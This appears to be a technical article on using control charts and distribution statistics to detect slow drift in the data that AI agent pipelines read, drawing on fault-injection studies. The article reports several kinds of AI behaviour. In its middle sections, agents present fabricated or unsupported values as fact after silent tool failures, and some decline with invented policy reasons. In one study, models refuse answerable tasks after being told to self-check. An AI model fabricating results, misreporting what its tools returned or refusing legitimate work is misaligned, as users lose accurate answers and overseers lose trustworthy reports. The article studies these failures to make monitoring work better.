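# Detecting sub-threshold drift in the inputs of deployed AI agent pipelines

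## What sub-threshold drift is and how a control chart sees it

Sub-threshold drift is a lasting decline in the quality of a system's input data while every item still passes every fixed check. In a factory, a similar problem occurs when a machine wears and the parts it makes move gradually toward the edge of tolerance, though each one still passes inspection. Since the 1920s, engineers have watched for this with control charts, which compare a measurement with its past values and signal when the difference is unlikely to be chance. AI agents have a similar weakness because they act on data from other people's systems, which can slowly get worse without ever returning an error.

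### What an agent reads

An AI agent is a large language model with tools, which are functions the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public agent tools by their direct effect. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or moving money, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, with downloads as a proxy for use. That growth makes bad inputs more harmful, because a stale figure that would give a chatbot user a stale answer can lead an agent with a payment tool to make a wrong payment.

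The tools in Stein's count all use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to databases, APIs (interfaces that let one program request data from another) and other outside systems. In a typical tool call, the model writes a request, and the harness (the ordinary code around the model) sends it to a server. The harness then adds the server's answer to the text the model reads next. The inputs of an agent pipeline are whatever comes back this way, including search results, database rows, API responses and retrieved documents.

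Agents don't always receive a tool's full response. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to paginate, filter or truncate long responses, and gives 25,000 tokens (word fragments) as the default cap in its coding agent, Claude Code. If a source's responses slowly grow past such a cap, the agent sees a smaller and smaller share of each one, even though the source is working correctly.

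The harness can measure properties of each input, such as its age, its length or the share of its fields that are empty. An input stream is one such quantity from one source, recorded over time. Most of the examples below use the hourly mean age of the records from one API. At present, reliability seems to come from engineering work like monitoring these streams. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 deployment teams, found that they achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better algorithms.

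### What hard thresholds check, and why they are wide

A hard threshold is a fixed limit on a single item or batch, and breaching it blocks the input or raises an alert. In the Model Context Protocol, for example, a server can publish a schema that describes the structure its results must have, and the client should validate each result against it. If the schema only requires the price field to hold a number, last week's price will still pass.

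Limits on the age of data are also common. dbt, a tool for building and testing tables in data warehouses, lets engineers set them in a configuration file. The example in dbt's *freshness* raises a warning when the newest record is more than 12 hours old and fails the check at 24 hours. The check uses only the latest load time in the table, so a table passes if one row arrived a minute ago, even if the typical row is much older than it was last month.

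Checks like these can miss silent failures, which are tool calls that report success but return wrong, stale, truncated or incomplete content. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists a tool that succeeds but returns an old cached snapshot. Silent failures amount to drift when a source produces them a little more often each week.

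One reason not to simply tighten the limits is that a hard threshold marks what users cannot tolerate, which may be far from what the source normally does. Alert fatigue is probably a more important reason. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes how engineers at Meta set alerts on completeness (the fraction of values that are not null), got too many false alarms, silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Tuning the thresholds by hand helped some of them but took a lot of work. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) had much the same complaint, and one spoke of people "getting bombed with these alerts". Hand-set bounds at their companies also went unmaintained as the people who understood them left. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023), from Microsoft, points out that large organisations run thousands of pipelines over tables with hundreds of columns,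 while engineers write their constraints one column at a time. The limits that stay in use are therefore probably loose.

Later sections also use the following example. An agent answers customers' questions using records from a feed, and the harness rejects any record that is 60 minutes old or older. The hourly average age of the records normally varies around a mean of 12 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

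### What counts as drift

From here on, sub-threshold drift means a lasting worsening in the distribution of an input measure while every value stays inside its hard thresholds. AWS's *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guide for teams that run agents, warns that static alerts alone miss "gradual drift that never triggers a single threshold". The guide is mostly about an agent's behaviour, such as how often it hands a case to a human, but the same reasoning applies to inputs.

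In American Laboratory's *Statistics in the Laboratory*, the analytical chemist Stanley Deming distinguishes a process that is within specification from one that is in statistical control, meaning that it shows only its usual variation. A process can meet either condition without meeting the other. Deming uses the statistician Donald Wheeler's term "the brink of chaos" for a process that is within specification but out of control, and predicts that managers will do nothing about it because everything still passes. For the feed, the specification is the 60-minute limit and the usual variation is the scatter around 12.

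Several other problems look like sub-threshold drift but need different handling. A sudden break is the easiest to handle because the hard threshold catches it without a control chart. For example, if the feed's server hangs and record ages jump past 60 minutes, the threshold fires on the first bad record. A single 58-minute-old record among hundreds of fresh ones isn't drift either, because ages are back to normal in the next hour.

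A change in the agent is harder to distinguish from input drift. Answers may get worse because of a new model version or an edited prompt, even though the inputs haven't changed. AWS wants teams to be able to trace a change in behaviour to a configuration update, a model update or a shift in the inputs. Measuring the inputs as they enter the harness mostly separates input shifts from changes in the agent, since a new model cannot make a feed's records older. But a new model may word its search queries differently and so get different documents back from an unchanged search engine.

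A control chart can't reveal that a source was wrong from the start, because it only compares new readings with past ones. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent 15 public research APIs requests with plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter. Eleven APIs answered at least one of these with a success status and a plausible but wrong result. In the worst case, the API ignored the filter and returned a count 691 times too large. If a pipeline uses that filter name from its first day and the resulting counts stay steady, the error becomes part of the baseline and the chart never signals. The response doesn't show the error either, so Dip and colleagues detect it with extra queries to the same API. For instance, they test whether the number of records that meet a condition and the number that fail it add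 up to the total.

### Chance, causes and the baseline

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart. He distinguished two sources of variation. Common causes are the many small influences that are always present. For the feed, these might be network traffic or the size of each batch. A special (or "assignable") cause is something new that a person could find and perhaps remove, such as a cache that someone set to refresh too rarely. Looking for a specific reason behind common-cause variation wastes time because there isn't one. People use a control chart to judge when looking for a special cause is likely to be worthwhile.

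A control chart needs a baseline, which is the period that defines normal behaviour for a stream, together with the mean and standard deviation estimated from it. AWS suggests collecting two to four weeks of data, which is 336 to 672 readings for an hourly stream. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) treats the baseline as a study in its own right, in which the analyst removes readings with known special causes before estimating anything, and says the field neglects it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists setting baselines and deviation thresholds as a gap in AI monitoring, and detecting drift as a barrier.

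Sigma is the standard deviation of the plotted quantity under normal behaviour, and it is the unit for shifts and limits. The feed's sigma of 3 minutes is the standard deviation of its hourly means, and individual records vary more than that.

The simplest chart has a centre line at the baseline mean and a control limit on each side, usually three sigma away. For the feed the limits are 3 and 21 minutes. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* puts the chance of a reading beyond three sigma at 0.0027 when nothing has changed and the readings follow a normal distribution. It also describes the choice of cut-off as arbitrary and dependent on how much risk of a pointless search the managers will accept.

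Two averages describe that risk and what it buys. ARL0 is the average number of points plotted before a false alarm when nothing has changed. ARL1 is the average number of points from a change of stated size to the alarm. For a chart that judges each point on its own, *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (SPC is statistical process control) gives the formulas

ARL0 = 1/α and ARL1 = 1/(1 − β),

where α is the chance that a point signals although nothing has changed, and β is the chance that a point fails to signal after the change. With α at 0.0027, ARL0 is about 370 points. On the hourly feed that means a false alarm roughly every 15 days.

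A low ARL0 can make a monitoring system fail. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes data reviewers who got thousands of statistical alerts a day and went back to inspecting the data by hand. When there were few alerts, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the data had few anomalies that day or the thresholds were badly set.

All of this assumes stationarity, meaning that a stream's mean, variance and dependence between points do not change over time. If the feed always runs slower at night, a single mean of 12 does not describe either night or day accurately. The public-health team had the same problem and found no alerting method that handled its shifting data without constant retuning.

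### Nine readings from the feed

Now the feed slips. Its mean age moves from 12 minutes to about 15, and these are the next nine hourly readings:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age (minutes) | 14 | 16 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Sigma above 12 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

The hard limit is (60 − 12)/3 = 16 sigma above the normal mean, and the shift has raised the mean by only one sigma. The 16 is a comparison of scale, not a probability, because the limit applies to single records and the sigma to hourly means. Assuming every record in these nine hours stays under 60 minutes, the threshold never fires. The mean age could triple to 36 minutes and every record would still pass, as long as the oldest stayed under the hour.

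No single reading looks alarming on the chart either, since the highest is 17 and the upper control limit is 21. But all nine are above the mean of 12. If nothing had changed, and each reading were as likely to land below the mean as above it, the chance of nine in a row above it would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. Averaging the readings gives stronger evidence. Their average is 15.4, and the average of nine independent readings has a standard deviation of 3/√9 = 1 minute, so 15.4 is about 3.4 standard deviations above 12, beyond the usual three-sigma limit. NIST makes the same point with a chart on which every point is inside the limits but the first 25 of 30 are above the centre line, which still means that something is wrong and should be investigated.

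A control chart tests a series of readings against its own history, so it can combine evidence that is too weak to act on in any single reading. A hard threshold can't do this because it tests each value against a requirement without using earlier values. Charts combine evidence in different ways. Run rules signal on patterns inside the outer limits, such as eight points in a row on one side of the mean. A CUSUM keeps a running sum of deviations, and an EWMA keeps a weighted average in which older points count for less.

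A one-sigma shift counts as small in this literature, but Zwetsloot and colleagues stress that "small" refers to statistical size, not practical importance. Three extra minutes may not matter to anyone who uses the feed, but a lasting shift is still worth investigating because it usually has a cause, which may make the shift grow.

The arithmetic above also assumed that the readings are independent, but in real feeds they often aren't. A backlog in one hour tends to spill into the next, so one slow reading makes another more likely. Nine in a row above the mean will then happen without drift more often than 1 time in 512, which makes such a run weaker evidence of drift.

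## Whether agents notice bad tool results themselves

An agent already reads the data its tools return, and it can sometimes spot an odd value that no schema rule covers. If agents reliably noticed when their inputs got worse, separate monitoring would matter much less. Several groups tested this in 2026, mostly by fault injection. They put code between an agent and a working tool, changed what the tool returned, and compared the agent's answer with the correct one. Agents usually noticed error messages but were much worse at noticing a wrong result in the normal format, which is what a degraded source returns.

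### Error messages and wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents notice a fault separately from whether they recover from it. The study tested six models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning) on 24 multi-step tasks such as booking travel or managing files. Three of the four fault types were loud, meaning that the agent saw an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. In the fourth, quiet type, the call succeeded but the result had a number changed by 20 to 60%, an item missing from a list or a field replaced. Across 1,920 runs, some without a fault, agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time after a loud fault and 58.8% of the time after a quiet one.

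The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free runs where the call had worked. If we treat the agent as a detector, α is about 0.27 and ARL0 is roughly four tool results, compared with 370 points for a three-sigma chart. The comparison is crude because a judge model inferred what each agent had noticed from the agent's text. Still, an engineer who used agents' complaints as an alarm would get many false alarms and miss about four in ten real faults.

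The split was even sharper in an experiment by Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance, but the tool never returned a usable one. Of 1,024 questions, they analysed the 688 that asked for something the tool's description covered. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool result couldn't support, or declined for an invented reason such as company policy. When the tool returned an error status, none of the responses under their main prompt were dishonest. When the status was "ok", the rate was 45.3% if the tool returned a redaction mark in place of the value, 23.3% for corrupted text, 18.6% for stale or expired data and 3.5% for a result that broke off before the value.

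Truncation looks almost harmless in that last figure, probably because the model could see that the value was missing. It does far more damage when enough data remains to compute an answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 tasks with real files and databases, using nine types of fault across 2,100 faulted runs. The share of those runs that ended in a confident fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B.

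The type of fault mattered more than the model. When the tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. In one, the agent summed half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. When the system denied access, the fabrication rate was 15.3%, and in 78.1% of runs the agent honestly failed to answer. To check that the content of the response caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues injected different responses at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data and 16.0% of runs with an explicit denial.

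### Accepting plausible data on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them, without retrying or flagging anything, and bases its answer on them. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. When the data were partial or malformed, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

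In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a model's choice of next action. They took 53 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop and altered one tool result in each. At 189 decision points, they recorded the probabilities that a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave to its possible next actions. After a failed call, the model leaned towards reading the order again. When the researchers instead changed the order's status to another valid value, the model's most likely action changed in 15 cases. It never changed to a tool that would re-read the order, and in nine of those cases it changed to one that modifies data. The researchers tested only one model and looked at single steps rather than complete runs, but their results suggest that a wrong status could lead an agent, for example, to modify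 an order it should have left alone.

Agents adopt bad data much more often when it is plausible. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 418 factual questions with altered web search results. Some of the wrong values had once been correct, such as the name of a former German chancellor, which is close to what a stale source would return. Agents adopted plausible wrong values in 68.0% of cases and unrelated values, such as "11" as the chancellor's name, in 12.6%. They adopted plausible errors less often from two other tools, a language model that wrote summaries (40.1%) and a program that ran code (35.5%).

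Even on questions that they had answered correctly without searching, the models adopted the plausible wrong value 56.4% of the time. Bad results can therefore be worse than none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents did far worse with shuffled tool results than with no results, even when the researchers gave them a much better search tool.

Agents don't always accept what their tools return. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), an audit of more than 32,000 cases of models using tools for mathematics, found that models followed their own reasoning over the tool's result in more than half of the conflicts it examined. This is plausible because a model can often do a calculation itself, but it can't work out what last night's stock count should have been. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted wrong values more readily for facts that change quickly than for facts that never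 change. Agents are probably even more likely to adopt wrong values from a pipeline's private records, since the model has no memory of those records to check against.

Agents sometimes cannot notice a bad tool result because nothing in it reveals the fault. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* audited 15 scientific databases that agents reach through a platform called ToolUniverse and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. The tests were built around suspected faults, so this rate is not an estimate of how common such failures are. The audit traced 52 of the failures to the databases' APIs and 25 to the wrappers, the code that passes an API's output to the agent. For example, one database of antimicrobial peptides shows each peptide's predicted activity on its website but omits it from the API response, so an agent that sees only the response cannot tell that it is missing.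 The agent in the audit, which ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, generally reported loud failures but often did not mention that results might be truncated.

Dip and colleagues built their main benchmark around the same difficulty. An agent queries a catalogue for the number of records that match two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only a number, so the result doesn't show whether a condition was ignored. Each model attempted 36 such tasks, twice each, under six types of fault. Seven open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulted runs on average.

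### Reasoning, model size and instructions

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their four agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial data. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning helped. The larger of their two Qwen models adopted 57.7% of plausible wrong search results with reasoning and 75.7% without.

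Kraishan got the opposite result. Reasoning models noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their non-reasoning counterparts, though they changed their next action more often, and both groups recovered about equally well. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, because an agent that noticed a fault but didn't write about it was counted as having missed it. Kraishan's result also rests on only three pairs of models, and is clear only in the Qwen pair. On balance, reasoning probably helps with bad data, but many errors remain. Even DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model and the best of Kaynar and colleagues' four agents, fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

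Using a larger model does not seem to help much either. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in 1,350 runs, a third of them with faults. They based the mix of faults on problems that users had reported in public code repositories for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. The faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one. However, about 71% of the faults in that mix were explicit errors, so the result is better evidence of how models cope with those than of whether they notice faults that raise no error. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally resisted wrong results better, but not with every tool.

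Another remedy is to have the agent check its work. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in which a tool's output is wrong but the underlying table is intact. For example, a tool might attach the highest revenue to the wrong store, and the agent could find the right one by rereading the rows. GPT agents in three software frameworks solved 92 to 99% of 118 tasks when outputs were clean, and their success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when outputs were corrupted. On a subset of 34 numerical tasks in one framework, three models solved every task with clean outputs. With corrupted outputs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 68%, Qwen3.6-35B 38%, and GPT-5.4-mini 32%.

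In Tao and Yin's tests, the success of a second attempt depended on whether it could read clean data. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% of 118 corrupted tasks in one attempt and all of them when Tao and Yin ran each task twice and took the second answer. When they gave the second attempt the first answer and asked it to verify that answer, it solved 90%. The corruption in these runs affected only the first relevant result, so the second attempt could read clean data. In a smaller test on 24 tasks, each run twice, retries were right in all 48 runs with clean data and in none of the 48 where the corruption covered every relevant field. In a further 1,572 runs, where the corruption could recur, Tao and Yin found 101 in which the agent checked its result and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned corrupted data.

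Retrying is unlikely to help with drift, because a source that has become staler is just as stale on the second call. Dip and colleagues studied faults that repeat on every call and found that sending each request twice left 74.4% of answers wrong. Most faults also seem to be lasting. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on a set of failures, about 91% of which were permanent, meaning that they recurred on every call until someone fixed them. That share may be too high, because people are more likely to report a fault that persists.

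Instructions have had very uneven effects:

| Addition to the prompt | Study and models | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report missing data and never invent values | Kaynar and colleagues, four agents | Fabrication on partial data | 38% | 40% |
| Briefly check each result | Kraishan, Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning | Quiet faults noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| A warning that this result failed a consistency check | Dip and colleagues, seven open-weight models | Wrong answers | 74.0% | 70.1% |
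| The same warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | Dip and colleagues, seven open-weight models | Wrong answers | 74.0% | 18.2% |
| State whether retrieval succeeded before answering | Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Dishonest responses | 14.10% | 0.87% |

General instructions to be honest or careful didn't help with quiet faults, presumably because the agent hadn't noticed anything wrong, though the honesty instruction did reduce fabrication after explicit errors. Sethi and colleagues got a much bigger improvement by having the model write a line saying "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer. In most of their cases, however, a careful reader could see that the value was missing or unreadable. Their instruction lists errors, empty results, redactions and data of the wrong shape, but not outdated data, so a plausible price from last week would probably still get an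 "OK". Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify did reduce adoption of plausible errors, for all three of their tools.

The warning in the third row is the most relevant to a team that plans to monitor its inputs. The agents were correctly told that the number was suspect, but most reported it anyway. Allowing them to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate still ranged from 0 to 59% depending on the model. Dip and colleagues cut the rate to 1.7% by having the harness withhold the number. So even a perfect alarm may achieve little if it only adds a note to the agent's prompt.

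### The newest models tested

Most of these figures come from small or older models, but two of the studies include stronger ones. Dip and colleagues ran their benchmark on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol. Without any safeguard, Luna gave wrong counts in 59.0% of faulted runs, Terra in 62.3% and Sol in 89.4%, even though Sol was the most accurate of the three when nothing was wrong. A warning cut Sol's wrong answers to 11.3%, but Terra and Luna still gave wrong answers more than half the time.

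Dip and colleagues also told the three models to run the consistency check themselves. Wrong answers fell to between 2.5 and 6.9%, but average accuracy on tasks without a fault dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models had apparently started refusing to answer even when there was no fault.

Yang and colleagues repeated their search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using some of the same questions. All four adopted plausible wrong values about half the time, and 33 to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. That is better than the average of the 14 other models, but hardly good enough to rely on. None of these experiments covers the stronger models that AI companies have released since.

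### One fault in one run, or a small change across many

All of these experiments put faults into individual runs and grade the agent on what it does in those runs, so they don't test whether agents notice drift across runs. In the example feed, a 15-minute-old record is ordinary both before and after the slip, and only a comparison with earlier readings reveals the drift. An agent that starts each run afresh doesn't have those readings, so using a more attentive model wouldn't solve the problem.

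The detection rates above therefore probably overstate how often agents would notice drift. Agents missed about 40% of Kraishan's quiet faults, even though those included numbers that were off by 20% or more and sometimes contradicted other things the agent had already seen. *SSCBench* (2026), an analysis of fault-injection tests, points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even if later tool calls exposed the error in only one of them. When a whole source gets slowly staler, further calls to that source won't expose the error. The harm figures also overstate the harm drift would do, because researchers usually choose faults that change the answer, and a small drift will often leave it unchanged.

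None of these experiments gradually worsens an input over many runs to test whether the agent notices. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, describes proactive drift detection as "largely absent from current systems". The closest to a test is an incident in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026), a report on a production system. An API switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A separate monitoring agent, which reviewed the logs of many runs in batches, caught the change because the distribution of values had shifted. A hundredfold jump is much easier to detect than slow drift, but the monitoring agent could compare new values with old ones, which an agent working on a single task usually can't do.

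## Choosing what to measure in an agent's inputs

A control chart plots one number per time step, but an agent may read hundreds of API responses and documents in an hour, so the harness first has to reduce them to a number. *popmon* (Brugman, Sostak and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitoring package from ING Bank that sorts the values in each time slice into a histogram. The package then computes either a summary, such as the mean or a percentile, or the distance between that histogram and one from a reference period. Summaries are easier to interpret and are usually enough for ages, counts and lengths. Distances help with text and categories, and with changes that don't affect the mean.

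### APIs and databases

Record age is the time of the call minus a timestamp in the record itself. The load time that dbt checks is a poor substitute, because it looks fresh whenever someone copies old rows into a new table. Charting a high percentile as well as the mean helps reveal staleness that affects only a small share of records. Suppose 5% of the feed's records start coming from a stale cache and are 50 minutes old, while the rest still average 12 minutes. The mean rises by only 0.05 × (50 − 12) = 1.9 minutes, or about 0.6 sigma, but the 97th percentile jumps to 50 minutes.

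The share of missing values is best measured separately for each field. If one field out of 40 goes from always present to missing in 40% of records, the average over all fields rises by only one percentage point. Default values and placeholders such as "N/A" should count as missing. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a user-profile service that returned cached or default values when it timed out. Its responses were valid but lacked critical fields, and the system that relied on them approved some requests incorrectly. The logs showed no failures. Someone found the problem only by comparing spikes in the service's response time with changes in the decisions, so response time is worth recording too.

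Record counts vary widely with the query. In *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one people-search API returned 28,417 records, 160,884 records or none for the same request, depending on its spelling and formatting. The mean of such counts mostly reflects the largest few. The median is steadier, and the share of empty results can have its own chart.

The harness should measure response length before it truncates anything. With a 25,000-token cap, every response over the cap has the same length after truncation, so the measure can't show further growth. The share of truncated results is the fraction of calls whose response hit the cap or held fewer rows than the total the source reported. Sources also truncate, and they don't always return an error. When Dip and colleagues asked ClinicalTrials.gov for more records per page than it allows, it just capped the page. If a source reports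 no total, a count that is repeatedly exactly 1,000 is a good sign of truncation.

### Document search

Most search tools return a relevance score with each document, so the average score of the top result is a stream that takes little extra work to monitor. The score is often the similarity between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A new embedding model changes the scale of the scores, so the baseline has to be measured again.

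A language model can also grade the results. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the retailer Target has a model score sampled recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours, and records the mean score and the share of pairs that score 3 or less. The researchers tested several judges on 421 product pairs that people had labelled, using AUC, the chance that a judge ranks a random bad pair below a random good one. OpenAI's o3 reached 0.871 and Target's own embeddings reached 0.794. The embeddings did well at finding similar products but worse at finding products that go together.

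A judge can also drift. A prompt that Nesen and colleagues tuned for o3 cut the AUC of another judge, GPT-5, from 0.836 to 0.528, barely better than guessing. A provider could have a similar effect by changing the model behind an endpoint without notice. Nesen and colleagues therefore store the judge's identity with every score, and they designed their drift checks to run alongside periodic rescoring of a fixed set of examples, where a fall in scores means the judge has changed.

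Another option is to save the results of a fixed set of queries, rerun them on a schedule and measure the overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of documents that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten that share eight documents have a Jaccard index of 8/12, or 0.67. The index also falls when one list is shorter, so *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) adds containment, which divides the number of shared documents by the length of the shorter list. If a search engine starts returning only five of the original ten documents, Jaccard is 0.5 but containment is 1, which points to truncation. Neither measure uses the order of the results. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) suggests rank-biased overlap where position matters, as it does for an agent that reads only the first few results.

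Each new set of results should be compared with the saved baseline lists. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) compares each set of Google results with those collected just before and after it, which works well for measuring short-term stability. But results that change slowly can look stable from one collection to the next and still end up far from where they started.

Overlap measures change, which isn't always decline, since new documents should displace old ones. Even a direct measure of quality can fall because the collection has changed. In *Still Fresh?* (2026), most retrieval models scored lower on a 2025 snapshot of a document collection than on the 2024 one. Some of the change in these measures is also random. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) compares two independent answers for each version of a collection to separate the effect of new documents from chance.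 Running each fixed search twice serves the same purpose.

None of this reveals relevant documents the search missed. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at JPMorgan that looks for them. A model lists the topics that the retrieved documents and the answer cover, writes questions about topics that seem missing, and sends those questions to the same search engine. Another model call judges whether the new documents add anything. Each new topic they add counts as a gap.

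The audit found an average of 3.77 gaps per query over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Replacing a hybrid search engine with a weaker keyword one raised the average by only 0.28, or 1.5 standard deviations, so a single audit could easily miss the difference. The gap rate (gaps as a share of all topics found) was steadier, but it was already 0.991 and 0.955 in two live systems, which leaves almost no room for it to rise. The audit costs about $1.70 per query in those systems, so it is better suited to occasional sampling than hourly monitoring. It also can't find a document that is missing from the collection.

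### Distances between distributions

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether today's applicants resemble the people on whom they built a model. To compute it, divide the values into bins. If q is a bin's share of the baseline and p its share of current values, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q),

where the sum runs over all bins. Here is an invented example for the feed, with shares that roughly fit its slip from a mean age of 12 minutes to 15:

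| Record age | Baseline share q | Current share p | (p − q) × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.023 |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| 10 to 20 minutes | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 20 to 60 minutes | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.051 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule to an earlier text. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. Under either version, the feed's slip would pass as no real change.

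The trouble with fixed cut-offs is that they ignore sample size. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses the fact that, if nothing has changed, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. Here n and m are the numbers of current and baseline values. With four bins, chance alone pushes this figure above 7.8 only 5% of the time. Against a baseline of 50,000 records, a PSI of 0.090 gives 4.5 if the current sample has 50 records, which is unremarkable, and about 45 if it has 500, which is overwhelming evidence. (Both assume independent records, and records from the same API call often aren't.)

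PSI is also sensitive to small bins. It becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not the other, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) shows that one rare category can dominate the total. Using bins with roughly equal baseline shares avoids most of these problems. So does switching to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that can't exceed ln 2, though it reacts less to shifts.

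The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and it needs no bins. In the table, the gap is widest at 10 minutes, where 55% of baseline records were younger, compared with 42% of current records, so the statistic is 0.13. It needs values with an order, so it works for ages but not for document types. The significance test based on it is too sensitive on large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a 50:50 split that becomes 50.5:49.5 in samples of 100,000, where the test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%.

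According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), monitoring tools for language models mostly use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for continuous measures and the population stability index (PSI) for discrete ones. To detect drift, it is probably better to ignore the standard cut-offs and plot each statistic hourly on its own control chart, with limits based on its normal variation, provided that each hour has a similar number of records. However, neither statistic shows the direction of a change, and PSI rises just as much when a feed gets fresher as when it gets staler.

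For text, PSI can compare the mix of languages, document types or source websites. Embeddings can detect changes in topic. The harness can average the embeddings of an hour's documents and measure the distance from the baseline average, or compare each document with a few reference texts. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) uses the second method to detect drift in an agent's persona and reports an AUC of 0.923. A more elaborate model that processes the two texts together reached 0.924 but took 36 times as long. Embedding distance is unlikely to detect wrong facts, because changing a price on a page from $45 to $54 barely changes the page's embedding.

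### Known-answer queries

The measures so far mostly describe the form of the data, but a source's contents can go wrong while its form stays the same. Known-answer queries, which are requests whose correct answers the team already has, can reveal such errors. The harness sends them on a schedule and records the share of correct answers as a stream. Good subjects for these queries are facts that no longer change, such as last year's closing price for a share, and facts that the team controls. For example, the team can update a test record every hour and measure how long the new value takes to appear in search results.

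Exact matching can be too strict. Li and colleagues compared responses by their record count and a fingerprint of the first five rows, and sent each basic request twice to see how much the response varied on its own. One count went from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between the two calls. They also repeated every apparent rejection, because one vendor used the same error code for a bad request and for too many requests. A scheduled query that doesn't repeat rejected requests could mistake errors caused by the harness's own traffic for a fault in the source.

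The expected answer has to come from outside the source, because a saved response, like a baseline, can contain an old error. Dip and colleagues found that the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gives a date format that the API silently ignores, so a query that follows the documentation would return wrong results from the first day.

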